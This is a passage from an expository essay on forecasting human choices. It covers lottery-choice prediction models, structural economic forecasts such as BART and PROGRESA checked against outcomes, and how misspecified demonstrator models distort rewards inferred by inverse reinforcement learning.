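| Network trained on online choices | 1.94 | 2.38 | 1.30 |
| Network trained on BEAST's predictions, then on online choices | 1.38 | 1.56 | 1.00 |

Every model did best in the setting it came from. The network trained on online choices predicted new online choices well, so it had not overfitted in the usual sense. But despite its large training set, it predicted laboratory choices much less accurately than BEAST did.

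The online participants divided more evenly between the gambles, even when one gave better chances throughout. Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online choices were noisier. They took the network trained on laboratory choices, assumed that some online participants were guessing, and added random error to the choices of the rest. This cut the network's error on the online choices from 2.77 to 1.53, lower than that of any other model not trained on those choices.

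In terms of the softmax rule, much of what the network had learned about preferences in the laboratory carried over to online participants, but the noise scale σ did not. A researcher who kept the laboratory noise scale would wrongly conclude that online participants cared less about the differences between gambles. Adding noise improved the network's predictions of online choices but made its predictions of laboratory choices far worse. A forecaster needs at least some data from the new setting to know how much noise to add.

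### Combining theory and machine learning

The table's last row shows another way to improve transfer. Training a network on BEAST's predictions before giving it the online choices reduced its error in all three settings. The 2018 contest winner instead used BEAST's predictions as one input to a machine-learning algorithm, along with 13 quantities based on the psychological mechanisms in BEAST. When Plonsky and colleagues removed either kind of input, the predictions got worse.

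The winner's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with BEAST's own, so the algorithm mostly made small corrections to a theory that already worked. This also makes its predictions easier to explain. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025), the later journal version of the contest paper, concludes that theory is useful even when data are plentiful and the theory alone predicts poorly. Plonsky and colleagues report that the hybrid beat deep learning on large data sets and generalised well across experiments.

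BEAST is also slow to simulate. Shoshan, Hazan and Plonsky, in *Using Machine Learning to Create an Adaptable, Scalable, and Interpretable Behavioral Model*, rewrote it in a form that computers can fit with the methods used to train neural networks.

### One person, several kinds of choice

All these tests use choices between lotteries to predict other choices between lotteries. The rational choice model is also meant to explain how long the same person will wait for money and how much they will give away. *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour* (Aguiar, 2026) uses data from 1,000 American adults who had each completed 26 lists of choices. In each list, one option becomes more attractive relative to the other with each row, and the person marks the row where they would switch. The lists covered eight areas, including known risks, unknown probabilities, losses, delayed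 payments and the division of money with others.

Aguiar hid one area of a person's choices and predicted it from the rest. He used TabFM, a Google model trained on artificial tables of data, without retraining it. For each hidden list, TabFM also received the answers of 100 other people. In a final test on 100 people, its predictions were off by 3.5 rows on average, compared with 4.3 rows for guessing the median answer. When Aguiar mixed up the visible choices so that each record combined several people's answers, the error rose to 4.5 rows. The improvement must therefore come from consistency in each person's choices across areas.

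That consistency is fairly modest. When Aguiar repeated the exercise for every person and every area, 46 percent of predictions fell within two rows of the truth, compared with 40 percent for the median. The figure rose to 70 percent when he hid only one list at a time and left similar lists visible. Adding age, education, income and reasoning test scores to the data on people's choices improved predictions by less than one percentage point.

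He then fitted a single random utility model to all 26 lists. TabFM summarises each question and the person's record in 2,048 numbers. Aguiar's model combines these, using the same weights for every list, into a predicted ideal answer μ between 0 and 1. An answer s has the utility

V(s) = −|s − μ|

and the softmax rule turns these utilities into probabilities. With one list hidden at a time, 66 percent of the model's predictions were within two rows, compared with 71 percent for TabFM itself. When Aguiar estimated the weights without any answers from the area he was predicting, the figure was still 63 percent.

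Strikingly, one set of weights works for risk, time and giving. But the utility function only represents people as preferring answers close to the one the model predicts for them, and doesn't measure how much anyone values money, patience or fairness. Such a function could fit any behaviour, as could the reward that only copied the bus manager's policy. The model would predict the effect of new payoffs only if TabFM's summary of the question changed in the right way, and Aguiar accepts that welfare comparisons for new choices depend on that summary being stable. He also set the noise scale by convention instead of estimating it, so he makes no claim about the accuracy of the probabilities. Because TabFM always saw 100 other people's answers to the hidden list, the test doesn't show that the method can predict answers to a question nobody has answered.

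### Language models as predictors of people

A language model can use an experiment's instructions to predict what participants will do, without a researcher first turning the task into numbers. Centaur, introduced in 2025, is an open language model further trained on Psych-101, a collection of more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicted new participants' choices better than specialised psychological models in nearly all of these experiments. It also did well on several kinds of task that were not in the collection. Smaller models and models without the extra training were less consistent on those tasks.

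Critics doubted that Centaur was using the instructions. When they deleted the instructions from some tasks, or replaced them with an order to always give the same answer, Centaur often still predicted the original participants' choices well. It can do this because its input includes each participant's earlier choices, which may reveal habits such as repeating the last answer. Such habits are less useful for predicting what people will do when the instructions or payoffs change. To predict that, a model has to connect the description of a task to people's behaviour.

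Language models without this kind of training may overestimate how rational people are. In 2024 Ryan Liu and colleagues asked several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, to predict people's choices in choices13k. The predictions were closer to always picking the option with the higher expected value than to what people chose. Liu and colleagues point out that people also tend to assume others are rational when interpreting their behaviour.

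Some of this gap may be due to the data. If the online participants in choices13k were unusually noisy, as Thomas and colleagues found, even a model that predicted laboratory choices perfectly would have overestimated how well they chose. The language models in the test are also several generations old. Newer ones calculate better, but they may not be any better at predicting people who calculate badly. If simulated people do choose too well, an economist who tests a pension scheme on them will overestimate how many real savers pick the best plan.

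## Forecasts checked against events in the field

In 1972 the San Francisco area was about to get a new electric railway, the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART). The official forecast was that it would carry about 15 percent of trips to work. McFadden (2002) recalls in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* that this figure was based loosely on gravity models, "with a dollop of BART boosterism". A gravity model divides a city into zones and assumes that more people travel between two zones if the zones are large and the journey is short. Planners could represent a wider motorway by shortening the travel time, but they had no good way to represent a railway that didn't exist yet.

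McFadden's team instead surveyed individual commuters in 1972 and, on a larger scale, in 1973. Their logit model described each way of travelling by features such as cost and waiting time, so they could add the railway as another option. In 1975, when the trains were running, they interviewed the same people again.

| Way of getting to work | Predicted share | Actual share | Error in percentage points |
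|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | +0.1 |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | +2.7 |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | +1.2 |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | −4.1 |

The forecast for the railway was almost exact, but the others were less accurate. McFadden writes that his team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". They overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport, so they underestimated how much getting to the station by car or bus would matter. They also overestimated how many people would use buses once the trains were running.

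The table shows roughly how far these errors cancelled out. The model predicted that 21.2 percent of trips would be on public transport, but the true figure was 18.4 percent. It also predicted that BART would carry 30 percent of public transport trips, but it carried 34 percent. Correcting only the public transport total would have made the BART forecast 5.5 percent, and correcting only the split between bus and train would have made it 7.1 percent. The team was therefore lucky to come within a tenth of a point, but either of these forecasts would have been far better than 15 percent.

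The logit model itself may have contributed to the errors. It assumes that a new option takes the same proportion of travellers from every existing one, as in the red bus and blue bus problem. If BART appealed more to bus passengers than to drivers, the model would predict too many people on buses and too few driving alone, and the forecasts had both of these errors. McFadden doesn't mention this explanation.

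Beating the official forecast is also limited evidence that commuters are rational, because McFadden's team had detailed data on individuals and no railway to promote. McFadden thinks people often misjudge their options, for example by responding more to parking charges than to the wear on their cars. He expects forecasts based on self-interest to be roughly right anyway, because people learn rules that keep them from straying too far from it. This argument applies better to commuters, who have plenty of practice at getting to work, than to someone choosing a pension.

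### Predicting the other half of an experiment

BART's opening was a single event, and other things changed between the forecast and the outcome. For example, petrol prices rose sharply after the oil embargo of late 1973, which may have pushed some drivers onto the trains. A randomised experiment avoids this problem. The researcher fits a model to the control group, uses it to predict what the treated group will do, and compares the prediction with the result. Both groups live through the same events and, apart from chance, have the same preferences, so a large error must come from the model.

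It may seem odd that people who never received a subsidy can reveal how others will respond to one. Todd and Wolpin (2023), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, explain the idea with a welfare benefit, and it works the same way for a school grant. Suppose parents have an income y, their child could earn w by working, and the government pays a grant g if the child goes to school instead. Let L be 1 if the child works and 0 if the child is at school. The family can then spend

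y + wL + g(1 − L) = (y + g) + (w − g)L

The right-hand side is the budget of a family without a grant whose income is g higher and whose child would earn g less. Suppose the parents earn 200 pesos a week, the child could earn 100 and the grant is 40. They have 240 pesos if the child goes to school and 300 if the child works. A family with no grant, an income of 240 and a child who could earn 60 would have the same amounts to spend in each case. If the control group contains enough families like the second, the researcher can use their choices to predict what the first will do.

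The calculation assumes that families care only about the total amount of money. If some are ashamed to accept a benefit, for instance, researchers can't estimate how many will turn it down from data on people who were never offered it. In that case, Todd and Wolpin suggest fitting the model to the treated group and predicting the control group. With either approach, researchers mustn't use the held-out group to adjust the model.

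### Rent subsidies in Pittsburgh and Phoenix

Todd and Wolpin credit David Wise with the first such test on a randomised experiment, in a 1985 study of housing subsidies. Venti and Wise (1982), in *Moving and Housing Expenditure*, had already made a similar comparison using data on low-income renters in two American cities. The experimenters offered some families a monthly payment if they spent at least a minimum on rent. Many families would have had to move to qualify. In the model, a family moves when the benefit of changing how much it spends on housing exceeds the cost and trouble of moving. Venti and Wise estimated from the control group that the average family, whose rent was about $126 a month, would give up $60 a month to avoid moving.

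| Outcome for families offered the subsidy | Pittsburgh, predicted | Pittsburgh, observed | Phoenix, predicted | Phoenix, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rent | $118 | $120 | $141 | $147 |
| Moved | 39% | 41% | 54% | 65% |
| Paid enough rent to qualify | 53% | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Qualified, among those who first paid less than the minimum | 22% | 32% | 31% | 40% |

Rents in Pittsburgh were easy to predict. When Venti and Wise simulated the control families there without any subsidy, the average rent was $121, so a prediction that the subsidy would do nothing would have been just as close as the model's. The last row is a harder test because it covers the people whose behaviour the subsidy was meant to change. The model's predictions for them were about 10 percentage points too low in both cities.

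Venti and Wise attributed most of the gap to the experiment. Families who knew that they wouldn't move had little reason to enrol, and more than a third of those who did enrol had left within two years. As a rough correction, Venti and Wise assumed that nobody who declined to enrol would have qualified. This lowers the share who qualified to 51 percent in Pittsburgh and 52 percent in Phoenix, close to the model's predictions. They concluded that the model might be more reliable than the experiment. The economist Harvey Rosen, reviewing what researchers had learned from the housing allowance programme, also thought that they hadn't needed an experiment to estimate how people respond.

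The explanation is reasonable, but Venti and Wise offered it after seeing the gap, and their correction makes the assumption most favourable to the model. An experiment can't be a severe test of a model if researchers trust its results only when they match the model's predictions.

A change in the rules can provide a similar test without an experiment. Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model of Child Schooling and Fertility*, describe a 1992 study by Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise of a firm that offered its workers over 55 a bonus to retire. A structural model fitted to earlier data predicted the departures better than a standard statistical model. Keane and Wolpin (1997) got more mixed results when they used young men's careers up to age 26 to forecast their later jobs. Their structural model did better than a statistical one for white-collar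 work and worse for blue-collar work. A version in which people ignored the future gave forecasts that weren't credible at all.

### School grants in Mexico

In 1997 the Mexican government began PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor rural families to keep their children in school. It randomly assigned 320 villages to start early and 186 to a control group. Children had to attend at least 85 percent of the time, and the grants rose with the child's grade. Together with smaller payments for food and health, the grants came to about a quarter of an average family's income.

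Todd and Wolpin fitted their model to data on the control families, and on the treated families from before any payments began. In the model, a couple decides each year whether to have another baby and whether each child will go to school, work for pay or stay at home. The data contained no differences in school fees from which to estimate the effect of a subsidy, so they used differences in what children could earn. A family gives up more income by sending a child to school where children's wages are higher.

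They then predicted what the treated families would do once the grants began. Among 12- to 15-year-olds, they predicted that 74.9 percent of girls and 77.1 percent of boys would attend school, and 74.4 and 76.3 percent did. The closeness of the match is partly luck, since the treated group contained only about 220 girls and 260 boys of that age, and chance alone would typically move the observed rates by nearly 3 points.

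The effect of the grant is harder to predict than the level of attendance, because most of these children would have gone to school anyway. One of the model's estimates was that the grant would raise girls' attendance by 10.1 percentage points. The experiment gave figures between 7.9 and 10.3 points, depending on the method of comparison. The model predicted a similar effect for boys, but the measured effect was smaller and usually not statistically significant. For children who had finished sixth grade but were behind in school, predicted attendance was 7 to 8 points too high, although the experiment didn't measure the effect on this group precisely.

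Errors may have cancelled out here too. Without the grant, the model's attendance predictions for 12- to 15-year-olds were mostly a few points too low. A model that predicts too little attendance without the grant and about the right amount with it must overestimate the grant's effect. Todd and Wolpin partly avoided this problem by calculating the predicted effect relative to actual attendance before the programme instead of the model's prediction of it. In the abstract of the published article, Wolpin and Todd (2006) say that the predicted effects "track the experimental results", which is fair for girls but generous for boys.

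### Whether a peso of grant equals a peso of wages

Todd and Wolpin used wages to predict the effect of a grant, which assumes that a peso for attending school matters as much as a peso the child would have earned by working. Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago tested this assumption in *Education Choices in Mexico* (2010). They fitted a simpler model to boys in both the treated and the control villages, which let them estimate the two effects separately. A peso of grant mattered about four times as much as a peso of wages, and a statistical test clearly rejected that the two were equal.

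In the experiment, the grant raised school enrolment by about 5 percentage points. When Attanasio and colleagues fitted their model to the control villages alone and modelled the grant as a fall in children's wages, it predicted an increase of 3.1 points. In their simulations, an actual wage cut of 44 percent, roughly the size of the average grant, raised the probability of attending school by only 2.1 percent. The model fitted to all the villages gave an increase of 4.7 points for the grant, but this isn't a forecast, because the fit had already used the behaviour of families offered the grant.

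Attanasio and colleagues suggest that an extra peso may be worth more to a family when a child is at school. Another possible explanation is that the programme paid the grant to mothers, who may have spent it differently from a child's wages. The effect of wages is also hard to measure. They had to predict what each boy could earn from his age, education and local adult wages, and to assume that these local wages didn't reflect differences in families' preferences. Their estimate of the wage effect was over three times as large in the control villages alone as in the full sample, which suggests that something else in the model may be wrong.

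Todd and Wolpin reply in their 2023 review that Attanasio and colleagues didn't fully specify the family's decision problem, so the same estimates would also fit a model in which the grant has no special effect of its own.

Todd and Wolpin's predictions for boys were too large, and a difference in the samples seems to explain this better than their model's assumption that a grant and wages matter equally. They studied only landless families, and they note that the measured effect for boys was larger among all families, and about the same as for girls. Attanasio and colleagues think the assumption might explain the error, but if a grant matters more than wages, a model that treats them as equal should predict too small an effect.

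The programme also changed the wages that both models relied on. With more children at school, fewer were available for work, and Attanasio and colleagues estimate that children's wages in the treated villages rose by 6 percent. Higher wages draw some children back to work, and accounting for this made the forecast from the control villages even less accurate.

### Using the models for other programmes

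Rawat and Rust compare structural models to crash tests, because a government can use them to try out a policy before imposing it on anyone. Both Mexican studies used their models this way. Nearly all young children attended primary school anyway, so the researchers simulated moving the grant money from the lower grades to the higher ones. Todd and Wolpin found that the original programme would eventually add about half a year of schooling per child, and that the change would increase this gain by about a quarter at the same cost. Attanasio and colleagues found that a similar change could almost double the effect on older boys. The two models differ on why grants work, so their similar results make the case for moving the money more believable. By 2010, the Mexican government was piloting two versions of the programme without primary-school grants.

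Todd and Wolpin also simulated a bonus of 30,000 pesos for finishing ninth grade. In the simulation, the bonus raised the share of children who finished by about 10 percentage points, but it added less schooling overall than the original grants and cost about 50 percent more. Slightly fewer children finished sixth grade, apparently because families concentrated on the children most likely to earn the bonus. This prediction depends much more on how far ahead parents plan. The experiment paid families throughout the school year, so its results are weaker evidence about a payment that might be several years away.

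Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) made a similar forecast, that charging only for the most engaging episodes of serialised fiction would raise revenue. A platform could test this by varying its prices at random, which is much easier than changing the rules for 506 villages. But a correct revenue forecast wouldn't show that readers are better off. *Just One More Clip* (Bao, 2025) fitted a model of temptation to data on a short American drama series and estimated that viewers watched 23 more episodes than they first intended, an increase of 82 percent. A model that treats every episode as wanted could predict sales well and still overstate how much viewers gain.

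### Serving in tennis

Professional tennis is a good test of maximisation because the players are highly practised, the stakes are large and there is little doubt that they want to win. A server who always aims at the same side becomes predictable, so the best strategy is usually to mix directions. If both players are choosing optimally, each direction the server uses must give the same chance of winning the game, because otherwise the server should use the better one more often.

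In 2001 Mark Walker and John Wooders found that win rates in a set of major tennis matches were consistent with the game-theoretic prediction that servers win equally often with each type of serve. Anderson and colleagues (2025) had much more data on serves and rejected that prediction. They used dynamic programming to calculate each server's best strategy against the receiver's observed behaviour, and found that most elite servers could have won significantly more often. They attributed the shortfall to mistaken beliefs about the chances of winning with each type of serve.

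If winning is taken as the reward, any departure from the best strategy must come from players' beliefs or from the way they choose. The data on serves can't fully separate the two, since a player with accurate beliefs might still find it hard to vary serves in the right proportions. The calculated gains also depend on receivers playing as before. A receiver who noticed the new pattern would adjust, much as firms do in Lucas's examples when a government changes its rules.

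### Insurance plans that cost more in every case

Suppose two health plans differ only in their premium and their deductible, which is the amount patients pay before the insurance starts to contribute. One has a deductible of $1,000, and the other has a deductible of $500 but costs $600 a year more. The second plan can save someone at most $500, so anyone who chooses it loses at least $100 however ill they become. Economists call such a plan dominated, because no degree of risk aversion can justify choosing it.

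Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor (2017) studied 23,894 employees of an American firm that offered many health insurance plans. Most of the employees chose a dominated plan, and their extra spending came to 24 percent of their premiums. Most also failed to switch to a better plan the following year.

Random error could explain part of this. Nearly every plan with a lower deductible was dominated, so an employee choosing at random would probably have picked a dominated plan. But in follow-up experiments with hypothetical choices, the main problem was that people didn't understand insurance, and the length of the menu mattered less. An economist who assumed the employees were maximising would conclude that they placed a high value on low deductibles, and might recommend more of the plans that were costing them money.

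Paying more than necessary isn't always a mistake, though. Temple University's *Paying More to Consume Less?* describes Xueming Luo's study of an online book platform, where a third of customers paid by the chapter even though they read enough for a monthly subscription to be cheaper. Luo explains this with a model of self-control, in which paying for each chapter encourages people to read less. The insurance plans differed only in what they cost and how they shared the bills, so it is harder to think of a similar reason for choosing an expensive one.

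### One person's insurance and savings

Even when people choose sensibly, preferences estimated from one decision may not predict another. In 2012 Liran Einav, Amy Finkelstein and colleagues compared six choices made by the same employees of a large American company. Five were about insurance, including health, dental and disability cover, and the sixth was how much risk to take with retirement savings. If each person has a single attitude to risk, the people who buy the most insurance should also choose the safest investments.

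People who chose more cover in one type of insurance tended to choose more in the others. The link between insurance and savings was much weaker, although it seemed stronger among people who knew more about finance. Einav and colleagues estimated that at most 30 percent of the employees made choices that could be consistent across all six decisions.

So someone's choice of health insurance predicts their choice of dental insurance reasonably well, but predicts how they will invest poorly. Aguiar similarly found that answers about one kind of choice only modestly improve predictions about another. People may have the same attitude to risk in both insurance and investment but misunderstand investments, or have other savings that the company's records don't include, so the weak link doesn't prove that their attitudes differ. Whatever the reason, a forecaster who only has data on insurance will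 predict investments poorly.

### Forecasts that stay in the drawer

Successful forecasts are more likely to become well known, so the famous ones probably make the models look more accurate than they are. Suppose 20 teams each forecast the share of commuters who will use a new railway, and their errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. There is about a 42 percent chance that at least one forecast will fall within a tenth of a point of the true share, as McFadden's did. If only that forecast becomes famous, readers who judge the method by it will greatly overestimate its accuracy.

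Nobody knows how many structural forecasts have failed without being published. In a related area, a 2014 study by Annie Franco and colleagues followed 221 survey experiments and found that those with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than those with null results. Researchers never wrote up most of the null results. A failed forecast isn't quite the same as a null result, and it may be easier to publish if it counts against a rival's model, as the forecast from Mexico's control villages did.

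Official forecasts are harder to hide. In 2005 Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared forecasts with outcomes for 210 transport projects in 14 countries. Nine out of ten rail projects attracted fewer passengers than planners had predicted, and the rail forecasts were too high by 106 percent on average. BART's official forecast, which was about 140 percent too high, wasn't unusual. These figures don't measure the quality of the models alone, because planners often have reasons to be optimistic. But they are a better guide than McFadden's prediction of 6.3 percent to how far a government should trust a typical rail forecast.

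Selection also happens within a single study, because researchers usually try several versions of a model and keep the one that fits best. A good fit to the data they used is therefore weak evidence for the model. Todd and Wolpin describe an analysis by Schorfheide and Wolpin (2016), in which a government hires two modellers and rewards them for how well their models fit. Modellers who see all the data can adjust their models to fit it. Holding some back lets the government check their predictions but gives them less to learn from. In one numerical example, the government did best by holding back half the data and showing the modellers only the treated group or only the control group.

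Comparing a forecast with what happened is a fair test only if the modellers don't see the outcomes until their model is final. The Mexican experiment was already over when Todd and Wolpin fitted their model, so readers have to trust that the results didn't influence it. McFadden's team made its forecast before the commuters had made their choices, so those choices couldn't have influenced it.

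## What goes wrong when the demonstrator is modelled wrongly

Inferred preferences are harder to check than a forecast of train passengers, because nobody can observe what the commuters really wanted. So researchers who ask whether IRL recovers people's preferences often use simulated demonstrators. They choose a reward function, program an agent to pursue it with some bias, and give its behaviour to an IRL method that assumes the agent behaves differently. They can then compare the inferred reward with the true one. Researchers also use theorems to make this comparison for every possible reward function at once.

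### Errors that do no harm

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the problem with two rules that turn rewards into policies. The demonstrator follows rule g, but the observer assumes rule f. Given unlimited data, the observer sees the policy g(R) that the true reward R produces and settles on a reward R′ for which

f(R′) = g(R)

The model f is robust to the error if R′ is equivalent to R, whatever R is. Two rewards can count as equivalent if they have the same best policies or, under a stricter definition, if they rank all policies in the same order. Both definitions compare the rewards in the environment where the demonstrator acted.

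For the driver at the fork, turning left is worth 9 and turning right 5. If the driver takes the better turn nine times in ten, however large the difference, an observer who assumes the softmax rule with σ = 4 infers a difference of 4 × log 9 = 8.8 instead of 4. The observer still learns that left is better. Skalse and Abate proved a general result for observers who use the softmax rule with values from the ordinary Bellman equation. The inferred reward has the same best policies as the true reward exactly when the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often.

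Many kinds of careless people meet this condition, but a commuter who keeps driving out of habit after the toll is introduced does not. Some demonstrators who follow the soft Bellman equation also fail to meet it. Suppose a straight road is worth 1 unit more than either branch of a forked one, and σ is 5. Under maximum causal entropy, the demonstrator takes the straight road only 38 percent of the time, because the fork offers two routes.

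If the observer needs the inferred reward function to rank all policies correctly, the noise scale is the only part of the softmax model that can safely be wrong. An error there multiplies the whole reward function by a positive constant, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

An observer who uses the strict model assumes that the demonstrator takes all of the best actions and no others. If the driver turns right once by mistake, the observer concludes that the two turns are equally good. If the turns are equally good but the driver always turns left from habit, the observer concludes that left is better.

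Even the errors that softmax tolerates can make a prediction wrong. With a toll of 6 on the left turn, the driver should usually turn right, but the observer who inferred a difference of 8.8 predicts the opposite. The true and inferred rewards give the same best route on the old roads, but whether the toll changes that route depends on the size of the difference.

### Almost the right discount factor

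An observer who assumes the wrong discount factor can get even the best route wrong. At the fork, behaviour shows that d + γD = 4, where d is the difference between the immediate rewards of the two turns and D is the difference between the junctions' values. Suppose the observer thinks γ is 0.5 when it is really 0.9. Then d = 14 and D = −20 fit the behaviour exactly, since 14 − 0.5 × 20 = 4. But with the true discount factor, the total is 14 − 0.9 × 20 = −4, so a driver with these rewards would prefer to turn right.

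Skalse and Abate proved that nearly every plausible model of choice has this weakness when the discount factor or the transition probabilities are wrong. They presumed, though, that if these were close to correct, the inferred reward would be too.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a small error in the model of the demonstrator can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. It measures the distance between two rewards after removing differences that don't affect how they rank policies, such as shaping, and scaling both to the same size. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in the opposite order, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. If the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, the standard models can't guarantee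 a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one.

The smaller the error in γ, the larger the rewards at the fork must be to cause such a failure, and they must almost cancel out. For example, if the observer assumes γ = 0.89 instead of 0.9, getting the best turn backwards by the same margin takes d = 716 and D = −800. An observer who knows that no junction is worth hundreds of units can rule out such rewards. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of these failures, but the restricted set has to include the true reward.

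A wrong probability has much the same effect. Suppose the observer thinks the commuter's chance of a jam is 0.19 when it is 0.2. Adding 190 units to the reward for a clear journey and subtracting 810 from the reward for a jam leaves the average value of driving unchanged at the observer's probability, so the data can't rule out this change. At the true probability, the change lowers the value of driving by 10 units and makes the train the better choice.

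Small errors in the policy itself can also reverse the inferred reward. With σ = 4, a driver who finds the left turn 0.04 units better takes it 50.25 percent of the time, and one who finds it 0.04 units worse takes it 49.75 percent of the time, so an error of half a percentage point is enough to confuse the two. Skalse and Abate proved that no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward can guarantee against this. The mistake makes almost no difference to this driver, but the distance measure doesn't show that because it scales every reward to the same size. The mistake matters more if the preference is small only because large rewards happen to cancel on the observed roads, since they may not cancel on others.

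The observer may also be wrong about which options the demonstrator has. Rachel Freedman and colleagues showed in 2020 that such errors can be catastrophic, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers them in the same framework as the others. If the commuter takes the train because they have only $2, an observer who thinks they could have driven concludes that a dollar is worth at least 9 units to them, when the true value is 4.

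### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) had reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they also began with a case where inference fails. In one example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1. They like low numbers if their preference parameter θ is near 0 and high numbers if it is near 1. But if θ is close to 0, they also greatly overvalue a tiny interval around 1. An observer who doesn't know this and sees them choose 1 infers that θ is near 1, which is almost the largest possible error. The interval can be so narrow that the person's choice probabilities hardly differ from those the observer assumed.

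Hong and colleagues proved that someone can construct a quirk like this for any set of demonstrations if the actions are continuous. They consider it unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to fall exactly on the actions in the data. Under a further condition, they proved that

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the assumed choice probabilities are from the true ones, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. The constant c is larger when the probability of each action depends more sharply on θ. The condition is roughly that if raising θ has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Some simple problems violate this condition. In one small grid, moving up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

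The bound can be very loose. For a wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues showed that D is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′))

With five actions, a largest reward of 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, this limit is 500. In the paper's experiment with similar settings, the unknown reward had to lie between 1 and 4, so the formula gives no useful guarantee there.

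The simulations by Hong and colleagues are better evidence. In three grid layouts, agents headed for a goal worth 3, past lava and a nearer stopping place worth 1, and moved in an unintended direction 30 percent of the time. Some agents underestimated this risk and others were too short-sighted. In all three layouts, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually as the assumed behaviour diverged from the actual behaviour. Hong and colleagues found the same in a spacecraft landing game, both for pilots who misjudged their engines and for pilots whose training had stopped early.

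Skalse and Abate proved that small errors can become large, but they stayed small in these simulations because the observer knew the form of the reward and had to infer only one number. A reward like the one with 716 and −800 wasn't among the candidates. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward fits the data best, which is usually false, and never establish when their condition on θ holds. The objections are fair, but an engineer who is missing only one weight is closer to the situation Hong and colleagues studied, while someone trying to find out what a stranger wants from life is closer to the one Skalse and Abate studied. Neither person can calculate D in advance, because it depends on the true reward.

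### Biases that reveal preferences

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a perfectly rational demonstrator is often not the easiest to learn from. They changed one part of the Bellman equation at a time to produce eight kinds of irrationality, including random noise, optimism, loss aversion and several forms of short-sightedness. They simulated each kind in 20 random MDPs with 10 states and 2 actions. A program given the demonstrator's exact bias used 3, 15 or 30 observed steps to update the probabilities of 64 possible reward functions.

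With enough data, seven of the eight kinds of bias had at least one setting that made the reward easier to infer than perfect rationality did. Optimism helped most, and only the bias modelled on prospect theory had no such setting. But many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference harder. Chan and colleagues compared the best setting of each kind, so their results don't show that a typical bias helps.

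For example, in a driving simulation, a car had to merge into a lane between two other cars. Its driver put one of four possible weights on keeping up speed and planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead. In the table, log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the program gave to the true weight, so lower is better. Guessing among the four weights gives 1.386. The last column comes from a different IRL method and shows how closely the inferred weights matched the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

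| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Match with the true weights |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 |

Drivers who looked 7 steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their weight on speed, so inferring that weight from their behaviour was no better than guessing. The short-sighted drivers who cared most about speed swerved off the road to overtake. The figures in the last column probably make that method look better than it is, because Chan and colleagues started its search at the true weights.

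### A short-sighted person mistaken for a noisy one

These benefits depend on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues had the program assume softmax noise instead, its inferences were often worse than they would have been with no data.

One example is a small grid with two rewards, a close one at the bottom and a more distant one at the top. The person plans at most four steps ahead, so they consider only the bottom reward and walk to it. An observer who assumes that they considered both rewards concludes that the top one can't be worth much more than the bottom one.

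A simplified calculation, without discounting or slips, shows how bad this can be. Each reward is worth 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, which gives 25 equally likely combinations. The top is really worth 4 and the bottom 1. Under the softmax rule, the probability of walking to the bottom is

1 / (1 + exp((top − bottom)/σ))

Chan and colleagues' main comparison used σ = 0.1. At this value, the observed walk has a probability of about e⁻³⁰ under the true rewards. The walk's probabilities under all 25 reward combinations add up to 12.5, so the observer's belief in the true combination falls from 4 percent to less than one in a hundred trillion.

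An observer who knows how far ahead the person looks learns only that the bottom reward isn't zero. That leaves 20 combinations, so the observer's belief in the true one rises only to 5 percent, but the observer still knows that the top might be worth visiting. A robot built by the first observer would keep taking the person to the reward worth 1.

Modelling a bias can help the observer even if some details are wrong. In many of Chan and colleagues' simulations, a program given the kind of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed softmax noise. Confusing two forms of short-sightedness also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness.

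### A wrong noise scale

If the observer in the grid example had assumed more noise (σ = 2), its belief in the true combination would have fallen only to 1.5 percent.

Overestimating rationality is also risky when the demonstrator has no bias and only makes random mistakes. Suppose an observer knows that one turn at the fork is 4 units better but not which. The left turn is better, and the driver's real noise scale, σ, is 4. In three trips, there is about a 16 percent chance that the driver turns right exactly twice. If that happens, an observer who correctly assumes σ = 4 believes with 73 percent probability that right is better. One who overestimates the driver's rationality by assuming σ = 1 is 98 percent sure of it. One who underestimates it by assuming σ = 8 is only 62 percent sure, but also learns more slowly from the driver's correct choices.

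Ghosal and colleagues (2023) studied how the assumed level of human rationality affects rewards inferred from several kinds of feedback, including demonstrations and comparisons. Overestimating rationality made the inferred rewards much less accurate. Fitting the noise scale separately for each kind of feedback improved them, even for simulated people whose biases no noise scale could describe correctly. When people acted very poorly, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations, even with the same noise scale for both.

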